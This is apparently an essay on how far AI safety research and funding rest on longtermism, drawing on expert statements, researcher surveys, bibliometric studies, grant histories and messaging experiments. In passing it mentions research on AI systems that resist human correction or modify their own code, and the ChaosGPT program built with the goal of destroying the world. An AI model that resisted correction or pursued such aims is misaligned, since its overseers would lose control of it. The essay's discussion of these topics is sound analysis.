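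Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had thought machines would take 30 to 50 years or longer to become more intelligent than people, and he grew more worried when he came to expect it sooner. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. Most people alive today could expect to live long enough to be affected.

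Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, became much more worried around the same time. He has often said he fears for his children and his young grandson. In 2025, when he launched LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI, he compared AI development to driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog with your loved ones in the car. His grandson is already alive, so a person-affecting view is enough to justify this concern.

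Three famous scientists are not a representative sample, and they may have reasons they don't mention in public. They also had some exposure to the movement's ideas. The third edition of Russell's textbook, published around 2010, already discussed Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI. But people can learn about a danger from someone whose moral views they don't share, and the reasons these three have given are mostly about people alive now or soon to be born.

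### The 2023 statement on extinction

Russell, Hinton and Bengio signed a statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its one sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it, as did Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress. So did Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to work on AI risk.

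The sentence doesn't explain why extinction would be bad, which made it easier for such different people to sign. A longtermist could be thinking of the trillions of people who would never live, while a politician could be thinking of the voters who would die. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is easier to understand in light of the politician's concern, because humanity would probably survive most pandemics and nuclear wars, and people usually fear them for the deaths they would cause. The signatures show that people can agree on the priority without agreeing on why, but they don't show how many signatories held each view.

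### Other AI researchers and the public

Most AI researchers worry more about other things than about existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 of them. In the summer of 2024, the survey team invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and 7.6% responded. When asked for the one thing about AI that most worried them, only 3% named an existential risk, and another 4% named aligning AI with human values or keeping it under control. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and job losses (7%).

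O'Donovan and colleagues treat this result as a corrective to AI safety's focus on "long-term, speculative risks". The result shows that existential risk is rarely an AI researcher's greatest worry, but not that few researchers take it seriously. A person who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a 60% chance of mass unemployment might well name unemployment as their greatest worry. The answers also date from 2024, and AI has become far more capable since.

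Calling the risks long-term also assumes an answer to the question at issue. Hinton's 30 years is shorter than the period many mortgages and pension plans cover. Someone who thinks he is wrong about AI disagrees with him on an empirical question, not on how much future generations matter.

The American public seems to worry about extinction without being longtermist. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). Yet most people in the survey that Shulman and Thornley cite did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked plainly. The two surveys questioned different people in different years, but it would be hard to explain the 73% by a widespread belief in longtermism. The poll doesn't show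 how much people would give up to reduce the danger.

### What AI safety researchers publish

Published research also shows what the field does, although a paper on making a model more reliable rarely explains why its authors care. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them from peer-reviewed publications. They found nearly 2,800 candidates by searching two large databases in November 2023 and following references from 11 influential papers. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give safety as a motivation, or applied only to a narrow use.

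Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the type of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples or corrupted images that cause a system to make mistakes. Other groups covered deliberate attacks, poor monitoring, and systems that behave dangerously while learning by trial and error. The smallest covered "undesirable behavior", including whether a system would let people correct it or might modify its own code. Much of the work resembles safety engineering for aircraft and medicines, and researchers can do it without holding any view on the far future.

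Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method made this result more likely. They searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and engineers call a system robust when it copes well with noise. They also left out most work that was not peer-reviewed, including discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people most concerned about catastrophes often publish. They acknowledge these omissions. Their review shows that a large body of safety research has little visible connection to longtermism, but not what share of the whole field that research makes up.

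Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who works with whom. They used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI ethics is concerned with problems such as discrimination and the accountability of companies. They labelled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if it used terms from only one of the two lists, which gave 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers. The other 609 used terms from both.

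Roytburg and Miller then connected authors who had written papers together and found that 83% of the connections stayed within one field. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. They tested the separation by shuffling the labels and rearranging the connections at random, and found that chance could not explain it.

Even so, many researchers are interested in both subjects. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had published work that used terms from both lists. Keywords identify a paper's subject but not its author's philosophy. Roytburg and Miller describe effective altruism as a strong influence on AI safety, with long-term existential risk as its moral priority, but they base this on the field's history. They did not measure whether safety authors believed in longtermism, or whether that belief led them to collaborate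 less with ethics researchers. People also tend to write papers with colleagues who use the same methods and go to the same conferences.

### How the definition changes the answer

Whether AI safety is longtermist depends partly on what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the term to cover every harm from AI. They observe that many people in the field would accept this definition if asked. In practice, the same people often apply a narrower one and treat work on bias or privacy as marginal.

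The choice of definition makes a large difference to the numbers. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, existential risk and the problem of alignment and control together account for about 7% of AI researchers' greatest worries. Adding malicious use, misuse, misinformation, bias, privacy, and unreliable or uninterpretable systems raises the total to about 53%. The true share of researchers is somewhat lower because some answers fell into more than one category. On the broad definition, many AI researchers are concerned about safety, and it would be very surprising if most of them were longtermists.

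On the narrow definition, which covers only catastrophes from future systems, the field is much smaller and closer to effective altruism. Longtermists are probably common in it, since effective altruists who believe in longtermism also tend to support AI work. It also includes people like Hinton, who think such a catastrophe could happen within 30 years. We would most like to know this group's reasons, but nobody has asked them directly.

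One could also define AI safety by its purpose, as the attempt to protect humanity's long-term potential from AI. That would make the field longtermist by definition, but it would exclude anyone who did the same research for the sake of people alive today. If two colleagues with these different motives wrote a paper together on detecting deception by AI systems, only the longtermist would count as working on AI safety.

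Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition on practical grounds. They think researchers and governments would prevent more harm if they judged each project on its merits, without first asking whether it dealt with a catastrophe. A longtermist could accept this and still rank preventing extinction far above protecting privacy, because judging a project on its merits requires some view of how much future lives count. The broad definition lets people with different moral views work in the same field, but it doesn't settle how the field should divide its money among them.

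How AI safety is defined can also influence who joins the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that treating AI safety as a campaign against existential risk drives away researchers who want to make AI safe but don't accept the predictions or moral theories behind that campaign. If they are right, people who reject longtermism may avoid the field because they think it is longtermist, and a survey of those who remain would then seem to confirm that it is.

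## What grants and organisations show

Surveys have not established why AI safety researchers do their work, but some funders have publicly explained their reasons for supporting it. The field's main philanthropic funder since 2016 has been Open Philanthropy, which mostly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Grants are stronger evidence than survey answers in one way, because giving away $30 million takes more commitment than answering a question. But they can be harder to interpret, because a longtermist and someone afraid for their own children may fund the same research.

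### How GiveWell Labs became Open Philanthropy

The couple's giving began closer to global poverty than to the far future. According to the encyclopaedia article *Coefficient Giving*, Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, a book about what rich people owe to the poor, inspired them. They became the youngest couple to sign the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their money, and Tuna left her job at the Wall Street Journal to work on philanthropy full-time. In 2014 their foundation and GiveWell named their joint work, which had grown out of GiveWell Labs, the Open Philanthropy Project.

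Karnofsky told an audience in 2017 that he and his colleagues had spent the years since 2012 mostly on research to choose their areas, and that 2016 was their first year of giving at a high level. Giving that year totalled over $100 million, excluding gifts to GiveWell's top charities, according to the transcript (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy also made AI a priority in 2016, so AI was one of its areas when the large grants began.

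### Karnofsky's change of mind

By 2014 Karnofsky already cared about catastrophes, but he avoided the language of existential risk. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), a transcript of a discussion with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, he said he was interested in global catastrophic risks and saw little point in separating them sharply from existential ones. He and Beckstead also discussed a "5N" view, which values the far future at a small multiple of the present's value, not an astronomical one. Beckstead said refuges would obviously be a bad investment on that view, but interesting on the view he had defended in his dissertation. Karnofsky answered that how comfortable he was with a framework depended partly on what it implied.

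Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, explained why he had changed his mind about working on AI. He first met the argument for it in 2007 but held back because hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed worried. He guessed that the experts had good, unwritten reasons for their lack of concern, and that his own distinction between tools and agents might well be one of them. Then he got to know people in machine learning, saw how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a Future of Life Institute safety conference in Puerto Rico. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so the lack of concern among experts was not evidence that anyone had examined the argument.

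He had also changed his mind about effective altruists who reached strange conclusions by simple logic. He used to distrust them, but when his staff investigated the causes that excited them, such as farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, they found these causes outstanding by Open Philanthropy's own criteria. He had become less insistent on quick feedback too. Enough people in the history of philanthropy had shown great foresight, mainly by reasoning, for him to think it worth trying to imitate them.

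Karnofsky revised his beliefs about whether the danger was real, whose judgement to trust, and whether anyone could usefully work on a problem before it arrived. None of these changes concerns how much future people matter. In a separate essay in May 2016, he estimated at least a 10% chance of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within 20 years, a period most people then alive could expect to live through.

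Karnofsky called his own change of mind "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to take up AI. His opinion mattered this much because Open Philanthropy had designed its process to give great weight to the views of individual leaders. Moskovitz has since written that other advisers would probably never have mentioned AI or farm animals to him and Tuna.

In 2014, Holden Karnofsky said he could see how to do good in Africa but not how to do it for the far future. Years later, when the interviewer read him that remark in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he attributed a little over half of the change in his view to having thought about the subject for longer and learned what researchers could do about it, and nearly all the rest to progress in AI. He could now imagine developers building extremely powerful systems by scaling up existing ones, which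 made the risks easier to think about concretely.

### Whether the funders are longtermists

Someone else who works on AI risk reported that Moskovitz denies being a longtermist and says Karnofsky isn't much of one. Moskovitz's own comments are consistent with that report. In 2023, when Karnofsky was moving out of his role as co-chief executive, people on the EA Forum discussed whether work on existential risk would get less money. Moskovitz expected it to get more. He thought he and his colleagues were underfunding it "even without longtermism math", because another large funder had disappeared and he had come to expect powerful AI sooner over the previous five years.

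Moskovitz gave a fuller account in 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*. He had been investing in an AI company since 2012 and at first dismissed effective altruists' warnings as science fiction. He thought developers would keep a dangerous system off the internet and turn it off if it went wrong. Instead, they connected AI to the internet first, and somebody soon built ChaosGPT, a program with the goal of destroying the world. Moskovitz said he had stepped down as chief executive of Asana, his software company, partly to spend more time on pandemics and AI safety. He expects powerful AI soon and said that "these problems are now".

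Moskovitz thus changed his mind about how people would behave and how much time was left. His words "even without" are compatible with the view that longtermist reasoning could justify spending still more, and none of these remarks is an outright denial. But they make it likely that he would fund AI safety even if he counted only people alive today.

Karnofsky is harder to classify, because "not much of a longtermist" describes his moral views better than his case for AI work. In the podcast interview he argued that AI will probably be able to do all the key work of scientists this century. He said this could lead to a civilisation that spreads far beyond Earth and stays stable for a very long time, so we may have the last chance to influence it. This is close to Greaves and MacAskill's argument about persistent states, and he added that funding such work helps a huge number of people per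 dollar. But he also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that most claims about the far future are too unreliable to act on. He had "a lot of reservations" about the ethics common among effective altruists, and thought the weakest part might be the idea that any being able to feel pleasure or pain counts equally, even one in the distant future.

Moskovitz, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, was probably not motivated mainly by longtermism, but other people who shaped the grants may have been. He described the division of money between existential risk and other causes as one of the few decisions that four people, including Tuna, had always made together. Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy for years, had written a thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future.

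### Where Open Philanthropy's money went

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, studies the donors and organisations that try to prevent extreme harm from AI. Citing Open Philanthropy's records, it reports $330 million in grants for the field by 2023. Coefficient Giving (2025), as Open Philanthropy is now called, reported more than $4 billion in grants for all causes since 2014. The forum essay *EA is more than longtermism* (2022) ranked causes by the money they had received since January 2021.

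| Period | What the source reports | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Over $100 million for all causes | Gifts to GiveWell's top charities, and any division by cause |
| 2016 to 2023 | $330 million for reducing AI risk | Grants under other headings that also helped AI safety |
| January 2021 to spring 2022 | Global health first, AI second, then criminal justice reform and farm animals | Every funder except Open Philanthropy |
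| 2014 to November 2025 | Over $4 billion for all causes | Any division by cause |

The $330 million for AI is about 8% of the $4 billion total. The true share is probably higher, because the AI figure stops two years before the total does. AI funding was therefore a modest part of the donor's giving, though it was large for such a small field.

The 2022 ranking was meant to test the complaint that effective altruism had become only longtermism, and the author concluded that it had not. Two of the four best-funded causes had little to do with the long-term future, and neither did most work on global health. But the ranking covered a short period, which can mislead. Criminal justice reform ranked so high partly because Open Philanthropy was closing its programme and had given $50 million to a new organisation that would carry on the work. The author also acknowledged that funding for longtermist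 causes, especially AI safety, had grown.

Both the AI total and the ranking depend on how grants are categorised. Open Philanthropy has been the biggest supporter of 80,000 Hours, according to Podchaser's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), and money that helps 80,000 Hours steer graduates into AI safety may not appear as AI spending. A total for "longtermist" grants would be even less reliable. *Longtermist causes is a tricky classification* (2023) points out that the word sometimes refers to a donor's reasons and sometimes to a cluster of causes, such as AI safety and biosecurity. The cluster can exclude someone who works on the moral standing of animals for longtermist reasons and include someone who works on biosecurity because they fear a pandemic in 2030.

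Not everyone agrees that all of the $330 million improved safety. Early on, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and received a seat on its board for a few years. Critics say that the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so brought dangerous AI closer. Moskovitz considers it virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant, and thinks it would most likely have raised its next round of money sooner. He also says that Karnofsky, who held the board seat, used it to press OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety. Longtermists themselves disagree about what the grant caused.

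### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund, which rivalled Open Philanthropy for most of that year. Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run it, and MacAskill advised it. Its stated purpose, which Scott Alexander (2022) quotes in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, was to support "ambitious projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects". It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had reported $132 million in grants and investments. That was over a third of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI in about seven years, though only part of the fund's money went to AI.

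This fund's motive was explicitly longtermist, so the evidence about Moskovitz doesn't extend to every large donor. But a donor who cared only about people alive today could have made many of the same grants. Alexander observed that the typical pandemic project supported by this fund, or by the smaller and older Long-Term Future Fund, was meant to prevent pandemics in the next 10 or 30 years.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their money and the company could not pay them. The fund's whole staff resigned, saying they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business that funded it. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

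FTX's collapse left much of the field dependent on one couple again. Moskovitz recalled that when FTX appeared it had "felt like plurality was happening", and that he became fixated on finding other funders as soon as it was gone. The loss of FTX was also one of his two reasons for thinking in 2023 that existential risk needed more money.

### Governments, companies and other donors

AI safety had donors from outside effective altruism before Open Philanthropy began funding it. Campos and Schiff name the investor Peter Thiel as MIRI's lead donor in its early years, and describe 2015 as a turning point because Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute digital coins worth about $665 million on paper, twice as much as Open Philanthropy had spent on AI by 2023. Donors outside the movement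 can still care about the far future. Musk, for example, recommended MacAskill's 2022 book on longtermism as a close match for his own philosophy.

Governments began funding AI safety later. In 2023 Britain committed an initial £100 million to the body that became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In 2025 the institute offered £15 million to outside researchers working on alignment, with partners including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a fund of just over $10 million in 2023, with help from several philanthropists. In October 2025 OpenAI's foundation promised a combined $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

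These figures cannot be added up to give the share of AI safety money that now comes from outside effective altruism, because they cover different years and some are promises. The largest item may be what AI companies spend on their own safety staff and computing, but each company decides for itself what counts as safety. A test that stops a chatbot from insulting customers might count at one company and not at another. The figures do show that a single public programme or private gift can now match years of Open Philanthropy's grants. Campos and Schiff also describe a shift of power from non-profits and universities to companies after 2022, because the companies could pay very high wages and had the most advanced models to study.

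Anthropic's founders could become larger donors than any of these. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has said publicly that the co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, but the causes that will receive it are not settled. Some of the founders have close ties to effective altruism, and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Karnofsky. Predicting grants for AI safety or global health from these ties would be a guess, so none of the money belongs in a total for either cause yet.

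### What the funders called the work

As funding grew, organisations kept changing how they labelled it. For several years, effective altruism's own institutions grouped AI with the long-term future and gave both considerable prominence. One critic counted pages in the second edition of the movement's handbook and found that AI took up 45.7% of the material on causes. Another list of complaints noted that the first round of a programme called EA Grants had given about 16 times as much to longtermist projects as to poverty and animal welfare combined. Neither figure distinguishes fear of AI within people's own lifetimes from concern for distant generations.

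Open Philanthropy also used the word "longtermist" for its staff. Good Ventures' *Holden Karnofsky on the Most Important Century* refers to "Open Philanthropy's longtermist team", and Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, describes her job as leading its Longtermist EA Community Growth team. By 2025 the word no longer appeared in the list of programmes on Open Philanthropy's website. The list put AI, biosecurity and forecasting under "Global Catastrophic Risks", along with a "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" programme. Karnofsky had preferred this term in 2014, though that may not be why his colleagues adopted it nine or more years later. He had left in April 2024, according to an editor's note on his *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*.

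The new heading is easier for someone with a person-affecting view to accept, because a global catastrophe kills people who are alive when it happens. But the heading fits some longtermist work badly. MacAskill would count a project to improve the values of a civilisation that has already survived AI as work on flourishing, but such a project doesn't obviously reduce the risk of any catastrophe.

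Good Ventures made a more consequential separation when it stopped funding several kinds of work, including research on digital minds, the conscious AI systems that may one day exist. Moskovitz said he generally thought the abandoned areas were valuable, but that they hurt effective altruism's reputation and were a burden on him and Tuna. In his view, work on digital minds, for example, encouraged people to think that AI safety was about machines waking up, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He hoped that a wider range of donors would take over. A funder of AI safety therefore gave up a subject that matters a great deal to some longtermists, partly so that people would not confuse AI safety with it.

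Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that the organisation took its new name in November 2025 to better reflect its role as a funder and adviser working with many donors. It had worked mainly with Good Ventures, but had since started funds that other philanthropists could join, including one to reduce lead poisoning and one to promote economic growth. Coefficient Giving said that its mission remained the same. The reason it gave concerns whose money it spends rather than which causes it favours, so the new name is not evidence of a move towards or away from longtermism.

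### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours changed its priorities more openly. In 2016 it ranked the world's problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and put AI first. Its reasoning mixed the longtermist and present-generation cases for AI safety, although a problem's importance depends on which lives count.

In March 2025 the organisation announced that it would focus its new effort on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well, while keeping its existing advice on other subjects available. It gave three main reasons: companies could plausibly develop such AI by 2030, the risks were serious, and few people had worked on reducing them. All three would persuade someone who cared only about people alive today, if that person accepted the forecast. The main change since 2016 was in the forecast, as it had been for Moskovitz.

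80,000 Hours narrowed its list of causes to one, but that cause was still wider than most people's idea of AI safety and included much of its older agenda. In a memo, a senior staff member said she wrote of "making AI go well" because readers often take "AI safety" to mean technical work on systems that pursue the wrong goals. She also had in mind preventing small groups from using AI to seize power, deciding how to treat digital minds, and working out what a good future would look like once catastrophes had been avoided. Longtermists have particular reason to care about the last two.

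### Two Oxford institutes close

The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Ord had worked on existential risk, closed on 16 April 2024. Its closing statement described growing administrative difficulties with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged. According to the statement, the faculty stopped the institute from raising money and hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The statement, which gives only the institute's account, mentions no dispute about longtermism or AI safety, both of which the institute had studied.

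The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, closed in 2025. Greaves was its first director, and it produced much of the academic work on longtermism, including *The Case for Strong Longtermism* and Thorstad's early papers criticising the view. The two closures came while AI safety was growing, but universities close research centres for many reasons, and the timing alone is not enough to show a retreat from longtermism. Longtermist philosophy continued without the institute, and *Essays on Longtermism*, which Greaves and Thorstad edited with Jacob Barrett, came out the same year.

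## Arguments for and against separating them in practice

80,000 Hours now concentrates on AI, and Coefficient Giving has stopped using "longtermist" for its programmes, but nobody has decided for the whole movement that AI safety and longtermism should be separated. Members have proposed three ways to separate them on purpose. Advocates could argue for AI safety without mentioning the far future, the field could have its own organisations and events, or the movement could change its name. Someone could support any one of these and reject the others.

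### Arguing for AI safety without longtermism

Scott Alexander made the best-known case for a simpler argument about AI risk in April 2022, in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He noticed that effective altruists often introduced the subject by asking whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today. But Cotra had forecast a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, so anyone under about 50 had reason to fear it for their own sake. Alexander thought that saying so would avoid both a dispute about moral philosophy and the charge that advocates ignore people who are suffering now. The conversation could then turn to what he considered the important question, whether we really have a high chance of dying soon.

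He also argued that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons rarely disagree about what to do. To find a disagreement, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and taking a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the options are equally good for people alive today, but a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war. Real donors almost never face such a choice. By Alexander's estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for $30 million. He thought $30 million spent on existential risk could probably achieve much more than that.

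Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures for AI contradict this last assumption. They imply that $30 million lowers the risk by only about 1 in 3 million, a third of what Alexander needs. His claim is most convincing to people who already think that the risk is high and the work is effective. He didn't discuss how long to delay superintelligence, the question on which the two views differ most.

Neel Nanda, in *Post 45*, had given similar advice two months earlier, soon after he joined Anthropic. Nanda works full-time on AI safety but doesn't really consider himself a longtermist, and he cares more about people alive now than about distant generations. He thought two claims were enough to justify most of what effective altruists do about existential risk: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance.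 (His own estimate for AI was 10% to 20%.) He admitted that both claims sound very strange at first, so he left out the philosophy, because every further claim gives a listener another reason to stop listening.

A 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The present-generation case also depends on one more researcher being able to reduce that risk, and Nanda's thresholds leave out this premise.

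Herd (2024), in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, argued that most people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away. In Herd's conversations, people who said AI would never kill us often turned out to believe that it wouldn't arrive in their lifetimes. Herd therefore recommends discussing when AI might arrive before discussing its dangers. Herd's evidence is these conversations and the short-sightedness of politics. One reader suggested that people might care more about the future if they could see how their choices affect it. If Herd is right, it was also hard to persuade people with the present-generation argument when most forecasts put AI decades away, and it is easier now that forecasts are much shorter.

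The simpler argument, which leaves out the trillions of future people, may suit voters better than recruits, because a student choosing a career needs a stronger reason than fear for their own life. A member of the movement pointed out that governments could scan wastewater for new pathogens, or use ultraviolet light to kill airborne ones, and that people would support this because they are afraid of disease.

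In a long reply to Alexander, MacAskill said he was happy for people to promote both ideas, but preferred to promote longtermism because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed. He worried that people who support a means without sharing the goal may make the wrong choices when circumstances change. Someone who gives up meat for their health, for example, may switch from beef to chicken, which harms more animals because chickens are so small.

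He described three ways recruiting people through fear of extinction could go wrong. They might ignore the danger that AI will lock in bad values without killing anyone. If AI progress slowed down, they might move on to something unrelated. Or they might realise how much they personally could gain from a successful superintelligence, decide that the risk was worth taking, and try to speed up its development. AI progress has not slowed since he wrote this in 2022. The third worry looks more serious now, because Bostrom has since calculated that people who consider only those alive today should often accept a substantial risk.

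Nanda answered that people have to accept the arguments about AI before they will work on it, however they first heard of it. He thought very few people who accept those arguments choose another problem because they don't care about future generations. He was more concerned about people who agree that AI is dangerous but stay out of the field because they think it requires them to care about 10³⁰ future people.

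Some members object that leaving out longtermism hides the real motive. MacAskill would be leaving out his main reason, and Alexander agreed that philosophers motivated by longtermism should say so. But Nanda would misrepresent himself if he gave the far future as his reason. An organisation that employs people with each of these motives can honestly say that the risk to people alive today is reason enough for the work, provided it doesn't deny the longtermist reason if asked. It should be especially open about longtermism with recruits who may later have to work on projects that only a longtermist would choose.

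### Which messages people prefer

Both sides made claims about psychology with little evidence in 2022. MacAskill cited earlier tests by Rethink Priorities in which AI came last among about ten risks that people wanted governments to prepare for. He concluded that longtermism might be the easier message. A reader replied that two of the three most popular messages in those tests were mainly about risk, including one about the threats your children or grandchildren will face.

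Rethink Priorities published three more pilot studies on the EA Forum in November 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $88,240 for such experiments. In one study, about 2,100 American adults saw the names of several ideas, descriptions of them, or both, and longtermism did badly in all three versions. In another, about 1,200 British adults rated ideas on a seven-point scale. Longtermism averaged 4.75, compared with 6.00 for AI safety and 5.95 for "global catastrophic risk reduction". Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. The average respondent still mildly liked longtermism, since its score was above the middle of the scale.

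These results are a good reason to keep the word "longtermism" out of a leaflet about AI. They provide less support for Alexander's message that AI might kill you and everyone you know. The description of longtermism was abstract and mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands of years away", while the description of catastrophic risk listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Respondents didn't read an argument for either. Many people may like the sound of AI safety without being afraid of AI. In the remaining study, with about 1,400 Americans, provocative descriptions of causes generally did worse than mild ones. For AI work, the provocative description mentioned extinction, and the mild one mentioned research and regulation.

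Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reported a more discouraging result for Alexander in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for advocacy and policy groups and were looking for ways to build support for regulation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced. If their explanation is right, moving the catastrophe from the distant future into the listener's lifetime won't help much with the general public. They also think that people already in AI safety are unusual in being moved to act by warnings of death, which may explain why people in the field expect such warnings to work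 on others.

Reactions also depend on the audience. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls in which Americans judged individual arguments for AI risk. The pollsters called the results "very confusing".

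Arguments for longtermism can persuade people too. *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports three experiments with 2,846 participants. In the first two, some participants read four pages of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, some watched ten minutes of a lecture by him, and the rest filled in a personality questionnaire. The lecture modestly increased agreement with longtermism in both experiments, by 0.43 and 0.21 standard deviations. The excerpt increased it only in the first. In the second experiment, participants could give away part of a possible $10 prize, and those who had read the excerpt or watched the lecture gave more to the Long-Term Future Fund.

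Syropoulos and colleagues also report that just under 25% of people score as longtermists on their scale without any persuasion. Herd's claim about humanity is therefore too sweeping as a description of people's stated beliefs, although agreeing with a survey statement requires no sacrifice.

The comparison group in these experiments didn't read an argument about protecting people alive today. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read either a longtermist or a present-generation argument for the same AI policy and then compared their support for it. Such an experiment would be cheap and would show which argument wins more support at first, but not what recruits do years later when circumstances change, which was MacAskill's main concern.

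### Separate organisations and events

In August 2022 a member proposed that work on existential risk should have its own movement. The proposer argued that nobody starting afresh would recruit people to prevent the end of the world by teaching them Peter Singer's ideas about charity and then asking them to include future generations. The campaign against climate change attracts people without teaching them ethics first. The proposer also thought the existing arrangement damaged work on global poverty and animal welfare, because the intense focus on longtermism put off people who might have helped with those causes.

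Longtermism was prominent at the time. The organisers of a 2022 conference in London handed out bookmarks advertising MacAskill's book, and three of the five sections on causes in the movement's introductory course dealt with longtermism. But this prominence doesn't show that charities lost support, and nobody seems to have counted the donors or animal campaigners who left because of it. British respondents to a Rethink Priorities survey rated effective altruism about as highly as action on climate change. Any loss of support is more likely among people who know the movement well enough to feel that it has neglected their cause.

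Separate organisations would also make it easier for AI safety to attract people who don't consider themselves effective altruists, which the movement's leaders wanted in 2024. Opponents of a split replied that many people who came to existential risk through effective altruism were sceptical of the cause at first. They argued that a shared movement lets people join for one cause and move to another later. The proposer answered that people already move easily between effective altruism and the rationalist community, even though the two have separate institutions. Another member doubted that the other causes fit together any better, since the movement already includes both development economists who think veganism is nonsense and vegans who worry about the welfare of worms.

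A more serious drawback is that a movement devoted to AI might stop asking whether AI is still the best thing to work on. Nanda conceded this and imagined early effective altruists using arguments like his to build a movement against global poverty that never took up longtermism. He said a movement built on his pitch might miss the next important problem in the same way. He accepted that risk for introductory talks, but wanted people who became more involved to learn how to compare causes.

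The director of 80,000 Hours' web programme defended that kind of teaching in a memo written after the organisation made AI its focus. She argued that nobody has a reliable plan for making advanced AI go well, so people working on it need to think for themselves and change course as they learn more. They will also face new moral questions, such as whether AI systems should have rights, or whether it would be good for the United States to win the race to build them. She argued that effective altruists have practice with such questions because their aim of doing good doesn't commit them to any particular method. She thought the professional AI safety community emphasised concrete work more and going back to first principles less. A new movement designed for AI might be better than effective altruism, but would probably take too long to build. She therefore wanted her team to keep teaching effective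 altruist ideas and encouraging readers to join the community, while also directing them to AI safety groups.

One commenter on the memo, who had funded both kinds of work at Open Philanthropy, recalled that in 2020 effective altruism had seemed necessary just to get people thinking about catastrophic risks from AI, and that the field had since grown much larger. Another commenter thought that people could work on AI safety without effective altruism for the moment, but that this would change once society had to choose between very different futures with AI.

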